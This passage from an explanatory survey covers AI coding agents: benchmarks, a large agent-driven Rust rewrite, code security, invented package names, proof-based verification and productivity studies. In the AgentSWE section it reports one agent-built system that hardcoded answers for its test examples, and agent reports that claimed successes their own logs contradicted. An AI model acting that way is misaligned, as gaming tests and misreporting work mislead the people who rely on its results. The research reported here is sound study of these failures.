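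A fresh start without the message did not help, so the information in the message made the difference. Two of the models also got the names of the failing tests, and naming them once worked about as well as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong. False alarms do little harm, since rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points.

The gain from the bare message ranged from 1 to 22 points, and for three of the ten agents it was small enough to be chance. Repairs also broke working code, and the share of chains in which a passing test later failed rose by 3 to 9 points. The experiment assumes a supervisor who notices every failure, which a real user won't. But a user who tries a new feature can usually describe what went wrong, and Cuadron and Gupta advise doing this before making the next request.

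### Requests that leave things out

BOBA-Bench describes each request in detail, but real requests are often much vaguer. Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of computer science, thought that this vagueness alone ruled out programming in ordinary language. In a 1978 note, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he argued that formal notation helps programmers rather than burdening them, because its few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language. He pointed to mathematics, which in his view made little progress while mathematicians wrote in words.

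Nobody can write "delete inactive users" in a programming language, for example, without choosing how many days a user must have been inactive.

Dijkstra was thinking of machines that translate a sentence into a program. A coding agent can handle a vague request as a good employee would, by asking questions or by looking at the existing software to work out what makes sense. That is a reasonable reply to Dijkstra if agents really do this.

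*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents investigate. Senior engineers wrote 60 tasks, most of them set in companies' private code, with deliberately incomplete requests such as "Make this faster". An AI model grades each attempt against a hidden list of criteria, and the attempt passes only if it meets all of the most important ones. More than half of these concern something other than whether the code works, such as warning about a risk or reporting honestly on what the agent checked. An agent can ask questions only in its final report, which ends the attempt, so it has to do the work without answers.

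Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, the best result among 19 models in November 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6%, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 33.9%, and 13 models passed less than 19%. The engineers built every task around a point where a leading model had failed, so agents probably do better on everyday work. Heiner and colleagues give no score for human engineers, who would presumably fail some tasks under such a strict rule.

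In one task, the user of a charity app asked for a way to split a donation among several organizations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and new database structures, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app could already split donations, and Opus had come across the code that did it. The project now had two systems for the same feature. A senior engineer would have pointed to the existing one and asked what was missing.

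Even a precise description of donation splitting in a formal language would have led to the same duplicate, because the request lacked a fact about the app, and Opus had found that fact without acting on it. Another task asks the agent to fix a typo in a configuration file. The fix is trivial, but applying it could replace the component that distributes traffic among the company's servers, and the agent has to warn the user. Dijkstra's argument applies to ambiguous instructions, but these two requests were clear enough. The difficulty was knowing whether to carry them out as written.

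Agents can also go wrong when the description is complete, if they have only a few examples to test against. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 25 jobs that involved building or improving other AI agents. In ten of them, the agent had to build a complete system, such as a tool that translates scientific PDFs, from a written requirement. It could test its work on two example cases, and the researchers then graded the finished system on six hidden ones. The best of five models averaged 19.1 points out of 100 on these ten jobs. On ten others, which involved adding features to existing software, the best average was 31.6.

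Eleven of the systems built from scratch scored at least 90 on the example cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. One contained stored answers for its two examples. The written requirement covered what the hidden cases tested, but the agents seem to have treated the examples as the specification and the text as background. Examples still helped one model on the PDF translator, where it scored zero with none and averaged 34.3 with two. Adding two more brought no further improvement.

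Many of the systems looked finished but hardly ran. In 58.1% of the hidden tests that Wang and colleagues traced, the system crashed, ran out of time or otherwise failed a basic check. Reading the code would not have revealed this. Excluding the weakest model, an AI judge gave the code an average of 44.2 points for systems that scored zero and 45.8 for the rest. The agents' reports were somewhat more reliable, but in 6 of 42 the agent claimed a success that its own records contradicted.

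The models in this comparison, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were no longer the strongest available by late 2026. Results also varied widely between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol did one job three times and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. A single attempt at a job this large is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do, and a customer who gets a bad result might benefit from having the agent start again.

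### Half a million lines in eleven days

Despite these results, agents have managed at least one very large project. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used them to translate the 535,496 lines of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job would have taken three engineers about a year. It took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of computation at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude Fable 5. The Rust version works in practice. Willison (2026) found it inside Claude Code in July, so it was running on a very large number of computers.

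Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's typical Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448 files. Within minutes they were overwriting one another's work, so Sumner had them change their instructions. Two other copies reviewed every piece of code before it was added. At the end of this stage, none of the new program worked. Claude then fixed the errors that the Rust compiler reported, got Bun's commands to run one by one, and kept working until the entire test suite passed.

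If each file had a 1% chance of containing a permanent mistake, the chance of a flawless translation would be about one in two million. The project succeeded because most mistakes were not permanent. Bun's tests check the program from outside and are written in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions. On one system they make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that nobody deleted or skipped a test. An agent working on Bun repeatedly got the kind of feedback that BOBA-Bench withholds.

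The old program was also a complete specification of the formal kind that Dijkstra wanted. When it was unclear what the new code should do, the answer was in the Zig file. Nobody had to decide what Bun was for or which features it needed.

Nor did the translation have to be flawless. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and the tests must have missed them, because everything passed before he merged the new code. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is a simplified version of one:

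```
assert(update())           // Zig: always runs update()
debug_assert!(update())    // Rust: the release version skips update()
```

In the release version, which users install, a necessary step no longer ran. A model that had learned what such a line usually looks like could easily miss this, as could a person. One mistake like this would make a chain fail on BOBA-Bench, but Sumner could fix it like any other bug, and by then the project had also fixed 128 old ones.

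The reviewers in this project caught real bugs before the code went in, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. The reviews on BOBA-Bench were hardly better than guessing, but Sumner's reviewers were told to assume that the code was wrong, saw early drafts, and during the translation could compare the new code with the original. A false alarm did little harm because the compiler and the tests came afterwards. Sumner gives examples of what the reviewers caught, but not how often they were wrong, so his account doesn't show that they were accurate.

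GitHub similarly rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent, which is now about 800,000 lines of Rust. GitHub's *How to choose the next safe step in application modernization* describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents. This project also started from a working program.

An existing program and a good test suite probably explain much of these successes, but nobody has repeated the Bun project without them to measure how much. The model, the money and Sumner's supervision also mattered. He spent most of the 11 days watching for problems and changing the agents' instructions when he found one.

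Agents can also produce a large system without an existing program to copy. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes software that three engineers built with Codex agents over five months, starting from an empty project. It came to about a million lines, though line count doesn't measure quality, and OpenAI sells the agents it used. The engineers split the work into roughly 1,500 separate changes, or 3.5 per engineer per day, instead of making one huge request. This gave people many chances to notice a mistake before the agents had built much on top of it.

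## Is the code secure, maintainable and provably correct?

Ordinary tests run a program on inputs its developers thought of. Attackers look for others, and programmers may later have to add features nobody had requested when the code was written. Code can therefore pass its tests and still be unsafe or hard to change, whether a model or a person wrote it. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, but only for the property someone chose to state. Models have recently become good enough at writing proofs to make such proofs practical for some ordinary software.

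### Flaws that ordinary use doesn't reveal

Suppose a website looks up users by name in a database that takes commands in the language SQL. The obvious way to write the lookup is to join the command and the name into one string:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

This works if the name is Ada. But if a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` into the name field, the database receives this command:

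```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since '1' always equals '1', the condition is true for every row, and the database returns every user. This attack is known as SQL injection. The fix is to send the command and the name separately:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The database now treats whatever the visitor types as a name. Both versions pass a test that looks up Ada. A test that looks up O'Brien would expose the first version, because the apostrophe ends the string early and causes an error, but somebody has to think to write that test. Public code contains many examples of both versions, so a model learns to write both.

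For *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot 89 tasks in which a careless solution would contain a well-known kind of flaw. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. The paper advised developers to stay "awake" and to use security tools alongside Copilot. The researchers had picked tasks where a flaw was likely, so the 40% is not a rate for everyday code. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, cites a later study of Copilot's code in real GitHub projects, which found security issues in 24.5% of the JavaScript snippets. Neither study had people do the same work, so we can't tell from them whether Copilot's code was less secure than a programmer's.

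Sun and colleagues found that in C and C++ projects, the security of new code written by 2026's agents depends heavily on the code around it. Their experiment doesn't allow a fair comparison with people, because they chose only places where human developers had once made a security mistake. It does suggest that agents will write safer additions for a company whose existing code is carefully written than for one whose code has many vulnerabilities.

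Flaws have also become more dangerous. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) states that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs. Obscure programs used to have some protection because few skilled attackers would spend a week studying one, but that protection is disappearing.

### Packages that don't exist

Most programs rely on packages, code that other people have published in a public registry. A Python programmer types `pip install` and a name, and the command downloads whatever the registry holds under that name.

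Package names follow patterns, which makes them easy to invent. Many Django add-ons are named `django-` followed by a word or two for what they do. A model writing code to check postal addresses may well name `django-address-check` as the add-on, whether or not anyone has published it, because the name is a likely continuation of the text and the model can't check the package registry without a tool.

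An invented package name usually does little harm, because the installation fails and the programmer or agent sees an error. It becomes dangerous when an attacker registers the name, because the installation then succeeds and no error reveals the mistake. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes how attackers can collect the names that popular models invent most often and register them in advance. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) therefore also counts a package as invented if someone first registered it after the model's training data ends, since the model can't have learned about it.

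In the best-known study, published in 2024, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models and found that at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models, and 21.7% of those recommended by open ones, did not exist. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) notes that the rate depended on the model, its size and the programming language.

Small models still often invent package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of the Python packages recommended by eight models did not exist. At least two of the eight have 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and nearly half of the names from one of these, a Qwen model, were invented. The average is therefore a poor guide to the leading models. The rate fell only to 19.3% when the models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling explains only a small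 part of the problem. Adding relevant retrieved text to the prompt lowered the rate to 11.5%.

An agent can check that a package exists before installing it, but this check doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. A company is therefore safer if its agents can install packages only from a reviewed list.

### Code that gets worse with every change

Code can be free of security flaws and still be hard to change. Maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, partly for this reason. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how the problem develops when agents keep extending their own code.

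The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first stage covers only Python files, and the second adds JavaScript and C++. Later stages add searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that scatters rules for Python throughout its program in the first stage will have a lot to rewrite. Each stage starts in a new conversation, with the code as the agent left it. This is similar to BOBA-Bench, except that here the agent has designed the whole program itself. The agent never sees the hidden tests.

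Orlanski and colleagues use two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity has piled up in a few complicated functions. They start from each function's cyclomatic complexity, CC, which counts the independent paths through it and rises with every decision such as an `if`. A function's "mass" also takes its length into account:

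$$\text{mass}(f)=CC(f)\times\sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and two with a CC of 5 and 25 lines each. The masses are 200, 25 and 25, so erosion is 200/250 = 0.8. Splitting the big function into four functions like the small ones would reduce erosion to zero.

None of the 15 models got through all the stages of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. That figure is low partly because each stage repeats all the earlier tests, so one early mistake can cause every later stage to fail. Counting only the tests for the new features, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1%.

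Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of complicated functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages because the model kept adding nearly identical branches for each new option instead of writing one helper function.

Human code was better on both measures. Across 473 open-source Python projects, erosion averaged 0.34 and verbosity 0.19, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents. Erosion increased in 53% of the human projects. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agents wrote small new programs, where a single function can easily hold most of the complexity. The researchers also based some of their patterns of wasteful code on what agents tend to write, which makes the agents look more verbose. But these problems with the method probably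 don't explain the whole difference, given its size.

Instructions can change the result considerably. The table shows GPT-5.5 with three different prompts.

| Prompt for GPT-5.5 | Stages with every test passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Avoid a list of bad habits | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Write a plan first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

When the prompt included the list of bad habits, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the average human project and nearly as concise. It also passed 11 fewer of the 196 stages than without the list, though the drop could be partly chance. For most of the models tested with these prompts, the code started better but still deteriorated from stage to stage.

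It is less clear how much this deterioration hinders the agents themselves. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from the first to the last, but a bigger program takes more work to change even if it is well designed. In BOBA-Bench, agents did almost as well on their own tested code as on the developers' code.

The best evidence on how easily human programmers can maintain code written with AI comes from *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a controlled experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals. Some participants first added a feature to a Java web application, either with or without an AI assistant. New participants were then randomly assigned the resulting code and extended it without AI. They took about the same time and produced code of about the same quality whether or not the first programmer had used AI, though the results don't rule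 out a small effect in either direction.

This is compatible with *SlopCodeBench*, where agents worked alone through as many as eight changes. The experiment took place in late 2024, when most assistants completed lines or answered questions, and a professional was in charge of a single change. A programmer who reads each suggestion can stop a function from growing to 240 lines.

### Does anyone understand the program?

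How easy a program is to change may depend less on the code than on whether someone understands it. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued this in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*. He used "theory" to mean the understanding that lets a programmer explain how a program relates to the job it does, justify how each part is written, and see how best to change it. He considered this theory the main product of programming and thought code and documentation could not fully convey it.

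Naur's best-known example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. A second team wanted to extend the compiler to a slightly larger language. It had the code, full documentation and advice from the original team, but it repeatedly proposed patches that would have ruined the design. The original team could see at once how to get the same result within the existing structure. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. He thought a new team should normally solve the problem afresh instead of trying to revive the old code.

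People who doubt that language models can develop software often use this argument. An agent remembers nothing from earlier conversations unless someone saves notes for it, so it is always in the position of the second team. Some of the failures described earlier look a lot like Naur's example. Karpathy's agents kept trying to replace his own routine with the standard one, and Claude Opus 5.5 built a second system for splitting donations in an app that already had one.

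Human programmers are often in the same position, since they change jobs and many companies run software whose developers left long ago. An agent can also read a large part of a project every time it starts work and keep notes on the reasons for past decisions. Naur could answer that the second team had documentation too. But a strong version of his claim is hard to reconcile with BOBA-Bench, where agents handled most single requests well in projects that strangers had written. His argument seems more convincing about what happens to a design over many changes than about whether an agent can make a particular change.

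People who accept a program from an agent may not gain the understanding they would have gained by writing it. Gavran (2026) argues in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that agents leave us with an incomplete understanding of the programs they write, so we need other ways to make sure the programs are correct, one of which is proof.

### Why an unreliable author can write a reliable proof

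In a proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean, a proof is written in a formal language, and each step must apply one of a limited set of rules to something already established. A small program called the kernel checks that every step is valid.

The earlier proof about the larger of two integers has a case for each of the two possible answers. If the proof leaves out one case or relies on a theorem that doesn't exist, the kernel rejects it, however convincing it sounds and whether a person or a language model wrote it.

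Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, because if a model makes up nonsense, the kernel rejects it and the model has to try again. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts. With 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the kernel will identify it. A low success rate therefore mainly adds computing time. A high pass@k is less useful for programs that only have tests, because a wrong program can pass the tests too.

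### 123 libraries that shouldn't crash

Proofs about software used to take far too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

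The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. Random testing can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since there are about 10²⁴¹ different inputs of just 100 bytes. Anthropic turned 239 of these tests into formal statements that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory error such as writing where it shouldn't. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

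The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines. That is too much for anyone to read, but nobody has to because the kernel checks the proofs. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. In libexpat, an XML-reading library, one such bug caused the program to write past the end of its allotted memory when given certain inputs.

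The guarantees apply only to compiled programs for RISC-V processors, running a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, and they assume a model of how Linux behaves. Because the proofs are about the compiled program, a compiler bug can't undermine them. However, most personal computers use x86 processors, which run different machine code. The security firm Zellic is working on proofs for x86. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a similar proof for an x86 program and notes that x86 is harder to model. Where Claude had to fix a library first, the proof covers only the repaired version. Claude was also unable to prove the statements of some tests.

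The comparison with seL4 also makes Claude look somewhat better than it should. The seL4 proof shows that the software does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger guarantee than not crashing. The prime checker that reports 1 as prime never crashes, and neither does the database lookup when a visitor uses it to steal the list of users. Anthropic's researchers studied such bugs in December. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behavior that conflicts with the unwritten rules for how software should work. These bugs rarely cause failures that automatic tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of having models search for them, and the simplest worked best.

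Stronger proofs are possible when a full specification exists. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, conforms to the published standard. Agents can write new software along with its proof, too. *log who watches the watchers* describes a project in which ten agents wrote their own version of zlib and proved it in Lean.

### Proving the wrong thing

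Most software has no published standard, so someone has to write the specification, and a model can get that wrong as easily as the code. In the verification language Dafny, a programmer states what a function must achieve in an `ensures` clause, and the verifier tries to prove that the code achieves it. Here is a simplified attempt at a function that returns the largest number in a list:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
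  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this because the clause requires only that the result is not negative. For the list [5, 3, 7], the function returns 0 instead of 7. A proper specification would require that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can be "verified" without any proof that its answers are right. The study reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny code, using Claude Opus 4.7 on the HumanEval problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` clause, so Dafny had checked that they would finish and avoid certain errors, but not that their answers were correct. Only 1.9% referred to a separately defined specification. This was mostly due to the prompt, whose example had no `ensures`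 clause either.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any proof that isn't linked to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some of those tests may have been faulty, but in many cases the specification probably didn't capture what the problem asked for. Writing a good specification, the code and the proof together was still hard for this model, and the system's overall success rate on the second set, made up of contest problems, was only 7.8%.

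The same model often writes both the code and the specification, so one misunderstanding can affect both, just as it can affect code and tests. The proof may then be valid even though the program is wrong. Anthropic's project largely avoided this problem because the statements to be proved came from existing fuzz tests and described simple properties, such as not crashing.

Tolmach and Klaus conclude in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the difficulty has moved from constructing proofs to choosing what to prove and what to assume. They work for a verification company that sells help with those choices, but independent specialists make similar points. Wayne, who has long taught and promoted a language for specifying systems, objects in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) to the idea that such methods will solve the problems of AI-written software once and for all. Someone has to think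 of a property before it can be verified, and some properties can't be expressed in a given language. Keles is very optimistic about verification in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) but points out that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

A specification is usually much shorter than its proof, so a person has some chance of reading it. A person can also test it with answers known to be wrong. For example, testing the weak specification for the largest number on [5, 3, 7] would show that it accepts 0 as the answer.

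## Have the promises made for AI programming come true?

In January 2023, eighteen months after GitHub's first preview of Copilot, Matt Welsh published an essay called "The End of Programming" in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Welsh, who had taught computer science at Harvard and was running an AI startup, wrote that "the conventional idea of 'writing a program' is headed for extinction". Without giving a date, he said he expected that AI would eventually write all programs, with people at most supervising, and that people would train models to do the job of most software instead of having it written.

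In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted at a Council on Foreign Relations event that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. He said programmers would still decide what to build and make the main design decisions.

AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, but probably a much smaller share elsewhere. Programmers who use it produce far more code than before, while the amount of finished software has grown much less.

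### How much of the code does AI write?

Amodei's six months ended in September 2025, and AI was nowhere near writing 90% of the world's code. Even in February 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits (sets of changes that a programmer saves together) at about 4%. That understates AI's total share, since it covers only one tool and misses code that programmers accepted from autocompletion or copied from a chat. But to reach 90%, these other sources would have had to contribute more than twenty times as much as Claude Code. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with some coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, although this measure presumably counts a project where an agent did very little the same as one that an agent wrote entirely.

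In October 2025, Amodei said that his forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. The company's later figures are a little vaguer. In mid-2026 it announced that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its merged code, according to Tom's Hardware, and its August risk report put Claude's share at a "large majority" (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

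These figures suggest that the true share was well above 80%. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the code, each engineer would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as the typical engineer merged in 2024, which is unlikely when engineers now spend their time directing and reviewing Claude. At 90%, each would be writing 0.8 times the 2024 amount, which is more plausible. This is only a rough check because the two figures may not count the same code, but Amodei's 90% was probably about right for his own company by then.

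Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. This figure is hard to compare with other companies' figures, because a company can count lines, characters or whole changes, and can credit AI with a line that a programmer later rewrote.

### Why the share of code is a poor measure

A program's value depends on what it does, and the share of its code written by AI doesn't measure that. Compilers have produced nearly all of the world's machine code for decades, but that doesn't mean they do nearly all of the programming.

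AI's share of the lines of code probably overstates its share of the work, since agents tend to write more verbose code than people. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines of a new feature and an agent writes 900, making AI's share 90%. If a better agent did the same work in 300 lines, AI's share would fall to 75%, although the code would be easier to maintain. The programmer's 100 lines may also contain the hardest decisions.

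Anthropic acknowledges this problem, calling its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It has also published a figure that is closer to what an employer would want to know. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This success rate depends on the quality of the work, though it doesn't measure how much time engineers saved.

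### Are programmers faster?

The best-known early experiment seemed to justify the excitement about Copilot. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. A randomly chosen group with access to Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was wide, from 21% to 89%.

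The result was probably real, but the task was ideal for Copilot. Everyone wrote a program from scratch, and it was a kind that appears in many tutorials, whereas most professional programmers spend much of their time changing large existing programs.

In early 2025, METR tested how AI affected the work of 16 experienced open-source developers, most of whom had worked on their projects for years. It paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

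Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They accepted fewer than half of its suggestions, so much of the time they spent writing prompts, waiting and checking the results was wasted.

A trial with 16 people can't establish how AI affects programmers in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what would happen if METR ran similar trials repeatedly and the results varied as much as they do in medicine and economics. Tasks could plausibly take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI, and the probability that AI caused a slowdown on average is between 66% and 79%. The trial is better evidence that programmers misjudge how much AI helps them, because the effect they believed AI had differed from the measured effect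 by about 40 percentage points.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The table shows how AI changed how long tasks took in both experiments.

| Developers | Effect of AI on time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original group | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, ten of the original group | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
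| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new results an unreliable guide to how much AI helps, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one didn't complete any of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people more reluctant.

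One participant described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose nine of a developer's ten tasks take 2 hours either way, and the tenth takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total time from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer leaves out the tenth task, the experiment shows no effect.

Some developers also worked on other things while an agent ran, which made task times hard to record. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tried to correct for the missing tasks and people, and estimated speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with about 6% in METR's data overall. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favored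 a large speedup, so these figures test how much selection could matter and are not a best guess.

Asking people directly gives much higher numbers. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

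AI can make people much faster at a task without making their work much more valuable. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Building it by hand might have taken days, so the measured speedup is very large. But if the dashboard wasn't important enough to build without AI, the real gain is small.

Even the estimates of value may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

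### From more code to more software

Employers care more about what the company finishes than about how fast each programmer works. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied this using records of about 300 million events, such as code changes, meetings and completed tasks, at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026.

Companies adopted AI tools at different times, so the study can compare earlier adopters with later ones. Suppose one company starts using agents in March and a similar one in September. If commits rise by 18% between winter and summer at the first company and by 6% at the second, the method attributes the 12-point difference to agents. This works only if commits at both companies would otherwise have grown at the same rate. The study argues that this is plausible because the timing of adoption depends largely on how long security checks and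 legal approval take.

Assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, raised the number of commits by 9%, but their effects on other measures of code were too small to distinguish from chance. Agents raised the number of lines added by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

But companies did not clearly finish more work. Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues (tasks whose code had gone into use) and "epics" (whole projects or features). Both rose slightly after companies adopted agents, but not by enough to rule out chance. The data rule out a rise of more than 12%, but a gain of 8%, for example, would still be worth a lot to a large company, so the study doesn't show that agents were useless. Companies also didn't seem to be taking on bigger tasks, since the predicted length of the average issue did not change.

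In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 individual developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because a match from the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows how much weekly output had risen 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

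| Weekly output | Autocompletion | Agents supervised in real time |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Agents that work without supervision added still more commits. For all three kinds of tool together, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* brought these figures to a wider audience in September 2026.

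People may adopt a new tool when they start an ambitious project, which would make any tool seem to increase their output. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro soon returned to their usual number of commits, while users of Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled at 23% more. Busy periods therefore probably explain only a small part of the 109% rise for supervised agents.

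The effects on GitHub were much larger than in Chen and Stratton's data, partly because they measured whole companies, where many people may hardly have used the tools. The effects on GitHub were also largest for people who had been least active before. With supervised agents, the least active quarter made 217% more commits and the most active quarter 62% more.

The number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store since mid-2025, and a little in Google's Play Store. But in none of these stores has the total use of new apps in their first three months gone up, and a growing share of them don't reach even a modest audience. Many of the extra apps may be bad, or good ones may need more time to become known. The study doesn't establish which, and it doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable with only ten users.

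### The review bottleneck

Somebody has to check code before a company relies on it, and checking hasn't sped up as much as writing. If a team has 200 working hours a week, and each change takes 8 hours to write and 2 to review, the team completes 20 changes a week, with 160 hours spent writing and 40 reviewing.

Now agents halve the writing time to 4 hours per change. If people divide their time as before, they write 40 changes a week but can still review only 20. The team completes no more changes than before, and the pile of unreviewed changes grows by 20 a week. If code from agents takes 3 hours to review instead of 2, the team completes only 13 changes a week, about a third fewer than before it had agents.

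The team can do better by moving time from writing to reviewing. Each change then takes 7 hours in total, so 200 hours are enough for about 28 changes, a gain of 43%. That's a good result, but much less than the doubling the programmers experience while writing.

Chen and Stratton found signs of this bottleneck in real companies. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* describes the same problem in data from CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests for software teams. Across 28 million runs, activity was high on the separate copies of projects where developers try out changes, but the flow of changes into the main versions was flat or falling.

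Demirer and colleagues use a formula for how much of a gain survives each step, from lines of code to a finished release. If the previous step produces A times as much as before and human effort at the next step stays the same, the next step's output is multiplied by

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho}+(1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

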